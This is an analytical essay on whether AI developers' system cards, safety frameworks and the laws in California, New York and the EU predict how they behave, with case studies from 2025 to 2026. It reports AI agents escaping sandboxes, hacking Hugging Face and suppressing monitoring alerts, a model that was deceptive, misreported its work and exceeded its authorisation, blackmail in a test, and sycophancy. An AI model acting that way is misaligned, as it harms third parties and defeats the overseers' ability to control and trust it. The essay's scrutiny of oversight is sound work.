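Criticism of system cards, whether it comes from inside a laboratory or outside, can discourage developers from publishing them in detail. Readers can find many mistakes in a 200-page card, but they can fault a developer that publishes nothing only for its silence, and that complaint soon stops attracting attention. If the developers most willing to admit faults end up with the worst reputations, others will publish less, and outsiders will lose the information they use to judge every company.

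Going easy on poor cards would be a mistake. As models become more dangerous, developers that want to call the risk low will have a stronger incentive to slant the evidence, and faster releases will leave less time to check it. Sceptical readers give card writers a reason to work harder, and can help employees notice when their own company's argument is weak. Critics can also ask a test's designers whether the developer has interpreted the result correctly.

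A better approach is to criticise the card in full and put the same question to the companies that said nothing. For example, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters. A critic can call this a serious failure and then ask OpenAI, Google and xAI whether they have looked for similar gaps and what they found. If a company won't answer, its customers have no reason to assume its filters were better. Anthropic still has to answer for the gap, but it is no worse off for admitting it than a company that kept quiet.

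This rule is about blame and shouldn't affect how much anyone believes a card. A poor card can do harm that publishing nothing doesn't, by persuading people that a developer has dealt with a danger it has barely examined. Readers should give a weak test little weight even if they welcome its publication. The rule also shouldn't protect a developer that knowingly publishes false results, because that developer deserves harsher treatment than one that publishes nothing.

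## Why an open process is not yet a reason for confidence in conduct

A developer that publishes a long card, describes its safety committee and answers its critics looks more responsible than one that publishes nothing. A sceptic can accept that and still argue that the description is a poor guide to how the developer will behave:

1. A card describes the steps that the developer chose to report.
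2. A developer can follow all of those steps and still make a bad decision.
3. The developer can change the steps.
4. Outsiders rarely see whether the developer followed them.
5. **So** an account of a good process gives outsiders little reason to expect good conduct, on the next release or in matters that no card covers.

### How well the premises hold up

Developers choose most of what they report, and they can leave out the step that matters. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Alan Chan of the research centre GovAI distinguishes evidence about how models behave from evidence about the processes their developers follow. Chan gives xAI as an example of a gap in the second kind. An unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) had caused its antisemitic comments in July 2025, but xAI's risk framework of August 20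 described no measures to prevent such changes. A reader could have approved of every step in the framework and still not known whether xAI had fixed the step that had just failed.

OpenAI's study of GPT-4 and biological weapons shows that a developer can follow a respectable procedure and still reach a doubtful conclusion. OpenAI split making a weapon into five stages, from coming up with an idea to releasing the agent, and measured whether GPT-4 helped students and experts with each. With GPT-4, the students did better at three stages and the experts at all five. OpenAI then applied a standard correction for running several tests at once, which made its threshold for significance five times stricter, and reported no significant effect. Lawrence Chan, in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, objects that the correction suits unrelated tests, and these were five parts of one task. He writes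 that when the gains are added together, GPT-4 significantly helped people who already had some expertise.

This could happen without anyone lying or skipping a step. OpenAI would have passed a checklist item on whether the developer had corrected for multiple tests. The study came after GPT-4's release, so it didn't affect the decision to release the model, but a developer could make the same mistake in a test that does affect a release decision.

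The third premise is true of every voluntary safety framework, since a company that writes a policy can rewrite it. Rewriting isn't always bad, because a developer that could never revise its thresholds would be stuck with whatever it believed before it had seen the dangers. But outsiders have trouble telling an improvement from a retreat, especially when the developer doesn't explain the change.

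Alan Chan, who proposes more disclosure, acknowledges that outsiders would struggle to tell whether developers follow the processes they describe. Developers could misdescribe their processes to look good or by honest mistake. Outside evaluators could check, but none of the four that OpenAI admitted in November 2026 is examining whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

The premises are sound, but they show only that an open process doesn't guarantee good conduct. Openness can still be evidence of good conduct if careful developers are more likely to be open than careless ones.

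### What publication achieves

Publication lets outsiders catch mistakes that a developer's own reviewers let through. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* recounts that Anthropic disclosed in its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 that it would silently degrade the model's answers if a filter detected someone using it to develop frontier language models. According to Mentat's *The invisible downgrade*, researchers found the passage within hours, and Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy within two days. Users would have had trouble discovering the change themselves because Anthropic had designed it to be invisible. The episode supports publishing cards more than it supports trusting Anthropic's internal process, which had approved the policy.

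Publishing the system card for OpenAI's o1 model also let readers find a problem, but too late to inform the release. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon explained that the company had run its danger tests on an earlier checkpoint, which was worse at following instructions. Mowshowitz, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, concluded that the card described a substantially weaker model than the one OpenAI released.

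A published process also gives critics a record to hold the developer to. Alan Chan expects developers to depart from their plans, because the science changes quickly, but he argues that a departure without a good reason may show a lack of effort. Critics can notice a departure only if they have seen the plan. The details in such records are often reliable. Lawrence Chan found in 2024 that developers' headline claims were often misleading, while their specific claims about benchmarks were almost always correct and outright fraud was rare. He was writing about test scores, though, and a statement about what a safety committee discussed is much harder to check.

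Finally, a developer that admits faults may face a backlash, as Fortune noted after Anthropic reported in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in a test. A developer with worse results, or less interest in fixing them, has more reason to keep quiet, so an unflattering card is better evidence of care than a flattering one. A company that markets itself as the safe choice has less to lose from admitting faults, since doing so can help its reputation.

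### Costly signals

In October 2023 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University policy group known as CSET, published *Decoding Intentions*, a study of how governments and companies can make their intentions believable. It concerns costly signals, which it defines as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down or breaks its word. The study describes four kinds:

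- **Tying hands** means making a public commitment, such as a promise to test models, that would be embarrassing to break.
- **Sunk costs** are paid from the start, as when someone builds a large testing facility.
- **Installment costs** fall due over time. Continuing outside verification is an example.
- **Reducible costs** are paid up front but can be recovered later, as with an investment in AI models that are easier to interpret.

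CSET contrasts OpenAI's GPT-4 system card with Anthropic's decision to delay the first release of its chatbot, Claude. Researchers who wanted to understand GPT-4's risks received the card well, but it did less to convince people that OpenAI was committed to safety. OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months earlier, and competitors had rushed to catch up. Google, for example, created a "green lane" to get products through its reviews faster. Anthropic held Claude back until another company had released something similarly capable, and gave up possible revenue to avoid adding to the rush. CSET counts this as an installment cost. (One of the study's authors, Helen Toner, was on OpenAI's board at the time.)

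The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because OpenAI had also waited, releasing GPT-4 in March 2023 after finishing its training in August 2022. Still, a developer gives up much less by publishing a document than by holding back a product. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses "fakeability" for how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it is supposed to indicate, and treats it as one of the main challenges in designing such signals.

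Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 100 careful developers and 100 careless ones, so a reader who knows nothing else about a developer gives it a 50% chance of being careful. If 90 of the careful developers and 60 of the careless ones would publish a detailed card, then 90 of the 150 that publish are careful, and a detailed card raises the reader's confidence from 50% to 60%. If 30 careful developers and only 5 careless ones would withhold a profitable model, then 30 of those 35 are careful, and withholding a model raises the reader's confidence from 50% to about 86%.

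| Action | Careful developers who take it | Careless developers who take it | Confidence if the developer acts | Confidence if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a detailed card | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Withholds a profitable model | 30% | 5% | 86% | 42% |

The last column also shows that a missing card is stronger evidence than a published one, because few careful developers would fail to publish. On these numbers, outsiders were right to react more strongly to Grok 4's missing card than they would have to an ordinary published card. Releasing a profitable model is weak evidence, because most careful developers would do it too.

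The conclusion also depends on the reader's initial estimate. A reader who initially gave the developer a 20% chance of being careful would raise that to only 27% after seeing the card, and to 60% after seeing the developer withhold a model.

Anthropic sent both signals in April 2026, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview and published a long system card for it. If the two signals were independent, together they would raise the reader's confidence from 50% to 90%. They probably weren't independent, because a company that withheld a model for the publicity would also want to publish a long document about the model's dangers.

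Marcus suspects something like that in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*. He points out that Anthropic's valuation jumped after the announcement, and that two months later the company added some guardrails and sold access to the public. If withholding a model attracts investors, a larger share of careless developers will do it. If that share rises from 5% to 20% in the example, withholding a model gives the reader only 60% confidence, the same as publishing a card.

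However, delaying a release normally costs a developer money. Willison (2026) quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who argues that developers have only a few months after a release before competition cuts their margins, so each week of delay uses up time they need to recover their costs. Two months is a large part of that period. But Anthropic still gave the model to selected organisations during the delay and gained attention that most delayed products don't get. The decision to delay therefore seems better evidence of care than a card alone, though not as strong as the 86% in the example.

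Even a genuine signal shows only what a developer was willing to give up at the time. Anthropic's early delay led some people to expect it to avoid pushing the frontier of AI abilities. The company later released Claude 3, which it reportedly believed was noticeably ahead of other models, and reportedly said it had no policy against such releases. To predict a developer's next decision, outsiders need to know what would stop it from acting differently next time.

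### What safety frameworks commit developers to

A safety framework is meant to constrain the developer, but it can do so only as well as its wording allows. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria, adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its own decisions.

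Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 frameworks on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have made much stronger commitments without devising new practices. The gap between the median and this combined score was widest in governance, at 20% against 75%. Seven of the companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and most scored zero on having an executive dedicated to risk.

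Most frameworks left companies free to decide whether to take major steps like pausing development, using phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and did not make clear who had the final decision. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Several companies measured their risk relative to competitors, so if they all relaxed their standards together, each could still say it was no worse than the rest.

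These scores measure what companies wrote, and Stelling and colleagues warn that practice may differ. A developer might do far more than it promised, perhaps because its lawyers advised against promising more. The scores are also low partly because the field is new. But the study weakens the case for using frameworks to predict conduct, since an outsider can't predict a decision from a rule that allows either choice.

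Even a specific promise may not last. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had weakened some commitments without clear justification. Anthropic's framework was rated highest, but two months after the study the company replaced it with one that no longer contained its commitment to pause.

### What the law requires

Laws can deter developers from ignoring their processes or lying about them. California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI, and developers can use the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with its AI Act.

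| | What the developer must publish or file | Can it be punished for false statements? | Does anyone have to approve a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A framework and a report on each new frontier model; confidential summaries of risks from internal use | Yes, up to $1 million per violation | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar documents, plus a disclosure statement filed with a state office | Yes | No |
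| EU code of practice | A framework and model reports, filed with the EU's AI Office | Yes, under the AI Act | No |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is the clearest example of what such duties can and can't do. It requires a developer to publish its report no later than the day it deploys the model, and a system card can serve as the report. Giving the model to a few outside customers counts as deployment, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

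These large developers must comply with their own frameworks, so breaking a published promise can now be illegal. They also may not make materially false or misleading statements about that compliance, and no frontier developer, large or small, may mislead people about catastrophic risk. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, even if they turn out to be wrong.

But the duty is only as strict as the developer's own framework. Carrying on past a stated threshold can break the law if the developer promised to pause there, but probably doesn't if it only promised to "consider" pausing. Developers therefore have a legal reason to be vague. They can also revise the framework, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. As the law is written, a developer could loosen a rule, release a model under the new one, and publish the change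 a few weeks later.

Enforcement is limited too. Only the Attorney General can sue, and the maximum fine is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that counts as large under the law. According to the California Assembly's analysis, legislators cut the maximum from $10 million, added the good-faith exception, and made the assessments of internal use confidential. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

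Employees who work on the most serious safety risks are among the few who know whether a company followed its process, so they may be useful as whistleblowers. SB 53 protects them if they report a violation to the authorities, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting. The protection doesn't cover contractors, whom legislators removed from the bill.

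New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), amendments signed in March brought it closer to California's law but gave New York's Department of Financial Services broad powers to make and enforce rules. The law firm Davis Polk says a new office in the department will share enforcement with the state's Attorney General. BillTrack50's January 2026 summary of the bill lists maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A permanent office with its own staff could ask questions before anything goes wrong, which would partly answer the complaint about verification in California, but outsiders can't yet know whether this one will do so.

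Under the EU code, developers send their most detailed information to a regulator, the AI Office. Alan Chan explains that this must include their model specifications (descriptions of how a model should behave) and, for behaviour connected to systemic risks, their risk thresholds, evaluations, safeguards and serious incidents. The Office can see material that a developer would keep out of a public card, but the public benefits only indirectly, by trusting the regulator to read it well. Chan also notes that the requirement probably doesn't cover behaviour outside those risks, such as a model's failure to follow the law.

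None of the three systems requires a developer to get anyone else's agreement that a release is safe before going ahead. A developer could publish an accurate report, comply fully with a weak framework, and release a model that most experts would have held back. Bans on false statements may also encourage developers to say less about catastrophic risk, because a company can't be sued for misleading opinions it doesn't publish.

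If the law makes all 200 developers in the earlier example publish a card, its existence no longer helps readers tell careful developers from careless ones, and the reader's confidence stays at 50%. The card's contents may still help, because California encourages developers to match or exceed the industry's best practice but doesn't require it. A developer that states which results would have stopped its release therefore gives readers information that a careless competitor could legally leave out.

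## Comparing stated processes with what developers did

Outsiders can use a developer's published process to predict its conduct, then check the prediction. For example, if OpenAI writes that deceptive behaviour can block a launch, outsiders can see whether it launches a model that behaves deceptively.

For each case, a reader should record what the developer had said beforehand, what happened and when, who made it public, and what decided the outcome. The developer's statement should come from the version of the document in force at the time, since the developer may have rewritten it afterwards. A fault the developer found and announced reflects better on its monitoring than one a victim announced.

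The hardest judgement is whether the developer's process or outside pressure determined the outcome, because even a careless company will stop when prosecutors and reporters are watching. It helps to ask whether the developer acted before outsiders knew of the problem, and whether its own rules called for what it did.

### Two launch decisions at OpenAI

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. Users complained, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

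OpenAI explained the mistake on May 2. Its standard tests had looked good, and users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy test that could have confirmed their impression. OpenAI had followed that process, including the expert testing, but it sided with the trial users and launched the model despite the experts' doubts.

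In the same account, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials went well. Nearly 17 months later, it had a model that tested whether OpenAI would keep this promise.

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests misreported what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking with users. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

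Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is what an outsider would expect from OpenAI's 2025 promise. It also put OpenAI at a disadvantage. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes that the news came the day before OpenAI's developer conference and on the day Anthropic launched a new model. But OpenAI still had a new release to sell. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that at the conference the company launched GPT-6.1 Sol, an update of a different model, at a fifth of Astra's price.

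OpenAI was also under heavy pressure that week. It had just paused training after one of its agents got past internet restrictions, a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue agents, and Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI deploying new models without outside safety checks. Releasing a model known to exceed its authority would have been commercially as well as morally reckless. OpenAI probably based its decision on the internal tests, but outsiders can't tell whether it would have acted on them without that pressure.

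OpenAI also didn't publish the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet. The model wasn't released, so it had no system card, and the public evidence consists largely of what Jain told a newspaper. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 in April even though it was more prone than its predecessor to pretend to be human. Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra was much worse than GPT-5.5 in this respect or whether OpenAI had become stricter.

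### The attack on Hugging Face and the pauses in training

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on July 20, 2026, gives an encouraging account of how the company handled problems with an internal model built to work alone for long periods. Staff who used the model saw unwanted behaviour that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. It reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks after restoring access.

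The pause was a small sacrifice because no customers were using the model. It is still good evidence about the process, because OpenAI's own monitoring found the problem and the company seems to have acted before outsiders pressed it to.

The next day, OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which had disclosed the intrusion on July 16. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the company's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents between July 9 and 13. The agents were supposed to be solving hacking exercises in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, but they seem to have gone looking for the answers instead.

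OpenAI's statement of July 20 may still have been true. It concerned the internal use of one model after OpenAI added new safeguards, whereas the attack came from an evaluation in which models ran with reduced safeguards. But the statement would have badly misled anyone who read it as a description of OpenAI's control over its agents in general.

OpenAI explained part of the gap a month later in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It said it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and the largest training runs, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. Careful readers of an earlier claim that OpenAI monitored its agents should have asked which agents the claim covered.

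Right after the attack, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28.

OpenAI says the security work brought "great cost and delays" and has given some figures. It estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches. TheWrap reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work around August. No outsider has audited these figures, but they describe a substantial commitment of computing power and staff.

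OpenAI's safety framework only partly explains this. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, at which the framework requires safeguards during development. But it linked the two-week pause to the Hugging Face attack and said it needed an approach beyond the framework. So in August OpenAI did more than its rules required, after they had not prevented a failure.

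Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing the release of one of its own models over cybersecurity. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

**The September pause.** In August, OpenAI had also published a rule that outsiders could check. If its monitors found a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they would page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expected those teams to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

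On September 20, an agent in a training run used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI says it contained the incident. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes but let the run continue for another two hours, until human reviewers stepped in. No court has tested either account. If the attorney general is right, OpenAI may have missed by about an hour and a half a deadline it had published a month earlier. OpenAI could reply that the deadline covers only highest-priority alerts and that this one was less serious.

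OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on October 1 with internet access blocked. OpenAI had written on September 1 that its responsibilities included a willingness to slow down when protections were insufficient, and it did so within the month. The agent's escape also shows that OpenAI had restarted its biggest run in August before its research environment was secure, although nothing links the escape to that run.

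### California's lawsuit

On November 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. He called the Hugging Face attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he also calls the company's safety promises deceptive. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published.

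Bonta's most important allegation for judging OpenAI from its disclosures is that the company had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but had told his investigators about more than 80. If this is true, the public knew of about a third of the incidents at most.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that OpenAI itself reported the cases behind the larger figure, and that they are not 80 confirmed attacks. Some may have been trivial, and OpenAI was still reviewing its models' past activity. It had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Even so, state investigators seem to have learned much more than anyone could from OpenAI's posts.

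The suit also shows that a developer's candour can be used against it. Bonta cites OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts, and its research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. He would have had less to cite if OpenAI had not investigated these problems.

The fines California is seeking are small. At $2,500 per defendant for each violation, they would total $200,000 per defendant if a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, though it could count them differently. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models, or to hand over profits, would matter much more.

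### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic used to promise to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded the company's means of controlling it, but it dropped this commitment in February 2026, in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic's reason was that a pause by one developer might make the world less safe. The least careful companies would carry on and set the pace of development, and the developer that paused would lose influence and the ability to do research on the best models. This is a serious argument, because a lone pause would do little to prevent a catastrophe that any of several companies could cause.

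But Anthropic already had competitors when it first made the promise. A promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and that is when a company is most likely to be behind or level with its rivals. Outsiders who used the old policy to predict how Anthropic would behave under competition were relying on a rule that the company later removed because of competition.

Anthropic announced the change openly. It has also since been more cautious than the new policy requires. In April, for example, it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release. In November it said that it may "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Someone who predicted Anthropic's conduct from its written policies would have had too much confidence in 2025 that the pause commitment would last, and in early 2026 would have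 expected less caution than the company showed without it.

### Two disputes over what a rule required

Sometimes outsiders know the rule and most of the facts but still can't agree whether the developer complied.

Anthropic gave its staff Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, and published its assessment of how the model changed its risk analysis 42 days later, on April 7. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that this was probably too late. The RSP required the assessment when Anthropic "publicly" deployed the model, and Anthropic treated the limited release on April 7 as public. But the launch partners for that release included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic said many of its partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

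The RSP did not define public deployment. The critic can't think of a principled definition that would cover a release to about 40 more organisations but not the earlier release to the partners. Anthropic might answer that the earlier access was for research, since it called the arrangement a "limited research access program". SB 53 makes a similar exception for development and evaluation. But the partners were using Mythos Preview to find flaws in real software, where a misaligned model could have done a lot of damage.

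Under the RSP, Anthropic also had 30 days to publish after "determining" that an internal model posed "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models". Counting from February 24, the deadline would have fallen in late March. But the policy sets no deadline for the determination itself, so Anthropic could have complied by making it in the second week of March, or avoided the requirement by never making it. It is also unclear whether the misalignment risk, which Anthropic rated "very low, but higher than for previous models", counts as significant. The critic asked Claude Opus 4.6, which answered that Anthropic had probably broken the rule, but the critic did not find its argument convincing and left the question open.

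The critic doubts that a few weeks' delay matters much for the risk of catastrophe, but worries that Anthropic may be unable to follow its own checklist, which might one day require it to shut something down. That seems the right way to weigh this case. The delay was a minor fault, if it was one, in a duty that required little of Anthropic.

OpenAI had a similar dispute in February 2026, as Fortune reported. Its programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex, was the first it had rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its overseers or sabotaging safety research. It accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the model without those safeguards.

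OpenAI replied that it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only when a model had both High cyber ability and the ability to work on its own for long periods, and it did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had the second ability. It accepted that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

OpenAI's staff may well have meant the rule that way. But an outsider who had read the text beforehand could reasonably have expected the safeguards, and would have learned of the narrower reading only when OpenAI had a model to release. Anthropic had done much the same when it narrowed its threshold for new biological weapons while assessing Mythos Preview. If developers interpret their own unclear rules when they have a product ready to release, outsiders should expect the interpretation to favour the release. Clearer drafting would help more than closer reading. For instance, Anthropic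 could define public deployment and set a date by which it must assess an internal model.

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

On July 30, 2026, nine days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Anadolu Agency, the tests dated back to April, and Anthropic had misconfigured them. The public learned of the earliest case about three months after it happened. The timing suggests that OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests, or at least to publish what it had found, though Anthropic did report the incidents itself.

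Anthropic handled the explanation less well. It told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later walked this back. The misconfiguration explains how the models could reach real systems, but it doesn't explain why they attacked them or show whether they had noticed that the targets were real. Anthropic's own August risk report had treated the incidents as a reason to be less sure about misalignment.

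Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode includes the letter in a list of complaints, which thezvi reproduces with a long reply from Dario Amodei. Calvin also lists the dropped pause commitment and Anthropic's separate framework for legal compliance, which he says has no binding provisions on internal use. That last complaint matters for predicting Anthropic's conduct because, if the framework that SB 53 makes binding doesn't cover internal use, breaking a promise about internal use in the RSP may have no legal consequence.

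Amodei defended the new policy and the compliance framework as necessary for flexibility, and accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter better. He answered by listing sacrifices Anthropic had made in the past year. Its biology filters are strict enough to block legitimate work, and competitors sometimes advertise that theirs are looser. Anthropic kept Mythos-class models from general release between February and June, and he thinks it lost much of a several-month lead as a result. It refuses to sell to companies controlled from China, and it supported SB 53 when regulation was unpopular.

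Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sacrificed a lot for these, but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced it to act, some of them not obvious to the public. The strict filters are the best evidence of how Anthropic will act, because it loses customers over them every day, and those customers can confirm that the filters block their work. An outsider can learn more from Anthropic's political positions about what it wants from governments than about how it will handle its next set of test results.

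### What staff report

Employees can see whether their company follows its stated process, and some have said that theirs did not. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and complained that it had been "struggling for compute", as Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* recounts. OpenAI dissolved the team that week. Outsiders could not measure how much computing power the team got, so they relied on people like Leike for reasons to doubt the promise.

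OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in autumn 2026 is harder to interpret. On October 1, the company said, without naming them, that they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures in work that involved an outside evaluator.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI told him, orally and without details, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied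 leaking OpenAI's intellectual property.

Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's fuller reply, which said that an investigation had found the three broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing safety work in good faith, and a company can enforce the rule more readily against people who annoy it. OpenAI may also have legal reasons for giving no details. But without details, colleagues can't tell what to avoid and may stop talking to evaluators altogether, as Wang warned.

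Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a pretext to pull back from METR. Five weeks later, OpenAI announced a new METR assessment that was narrower than METR had proposed. OpenAI therefore did not end the relationship, but the narrower scope gives his fear some support.

The broadest testimony appeared on November 24 in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and employees also told Mills they feared executives would put profits first.

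Two dozen people is a lot for a report of this kind, but they were anonymous, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones. Their fear about executives is also a prediction, so it doesn't show that either company had broken a rule. Mills describes both companies as holding back their strongest models, which is what a cautious process should require when a model can't be made safe.

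A model can be dangerous even while it is withheld from the public. The models that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests, and at least one was unreleased. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". If companies begin keeping their best models for themselves, as some insiders propose, the public will get no release-day system card for the models that most need one.

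### Studies of kept commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues tried to measure systematically whether companies keep their word. They wrote a detailed scoring guide for each of the eight commitments that companies made to the US government from July 2023 onwards, and applied the guides to what 16 companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

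These figures measure what companies could show in public, so they probably understate how much some of them did. A company that guarded its weights well but said nothing about it would have scored zero. A high score is also an unreliable predictor of later conduct. A year after the study ranked OpenAI first, its agents attacked Hugging Face, and California accused the company of misleading the public.

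Outsiders need almost no judgement to check whether a company has published a safety framework. The 20 companies that eventually signed the commitments from the May 2024 Seoul summit each promised to publish one by February 2025. When Stelling and colleagues scored such frameworks in late 2025, there were 12. So three in five companies had kept the easiest of their promises, and many of the frameworks left the hard decisions open.

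### How much the record can support

Set side by side, the cases don't favour either a simple trust in stated processes or a simple dismissal of them.

| Case | Did conduct match what the developer had published? | Who made it public | What seems to have decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | It followed the steps but overrode a warning | Users, then OpenAI | Good results in user trials |
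| Anthropic's pause commitment, February 2026 | It removed the commitment | Anthropic | Competition |
| GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards, February 2026 | Disputed | The Midas Project | OpenAI's reading of its own rule |
| Mythos risk discussion, April 2026 | Probably late | A critic | Anthropic's reading of an undefined term |
| Anthropic's test breaches, from April 2026 | No | Anthropic | Errors in setting up the tests |
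| Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | No | Hugging Face | Gaps in isolation and monitoring |
| OpenAI's August pause | It went further than the framework | OpenAI | The attack, along with Astra's test results |
| OpenAI's September pause | Yes, though perhaps too slow to stop the run | OpenAI | An escape that OpenAI detected, under public pressure |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Yes | OpenAI | Internal tests, under public pressure |

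In three of the nine cases, the developer did at least what it had said it would. All three came after the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI may have learned from the attack, or it may behave well only when under public scrutiny. To distinguish these explanations, outsiders would need to see what the company does once that scrutiny fades.

Nine cases are also too few to give a precise rate. Even if they were a random sample, three out of nine would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 70%. They are far from random, because cases become public when somebody finds them worth reporting. Nobody reports that a developer followed its rules on an ordinary release, which biases the record against developers, though any breaches that outsiders never hear about bias it in their favour.

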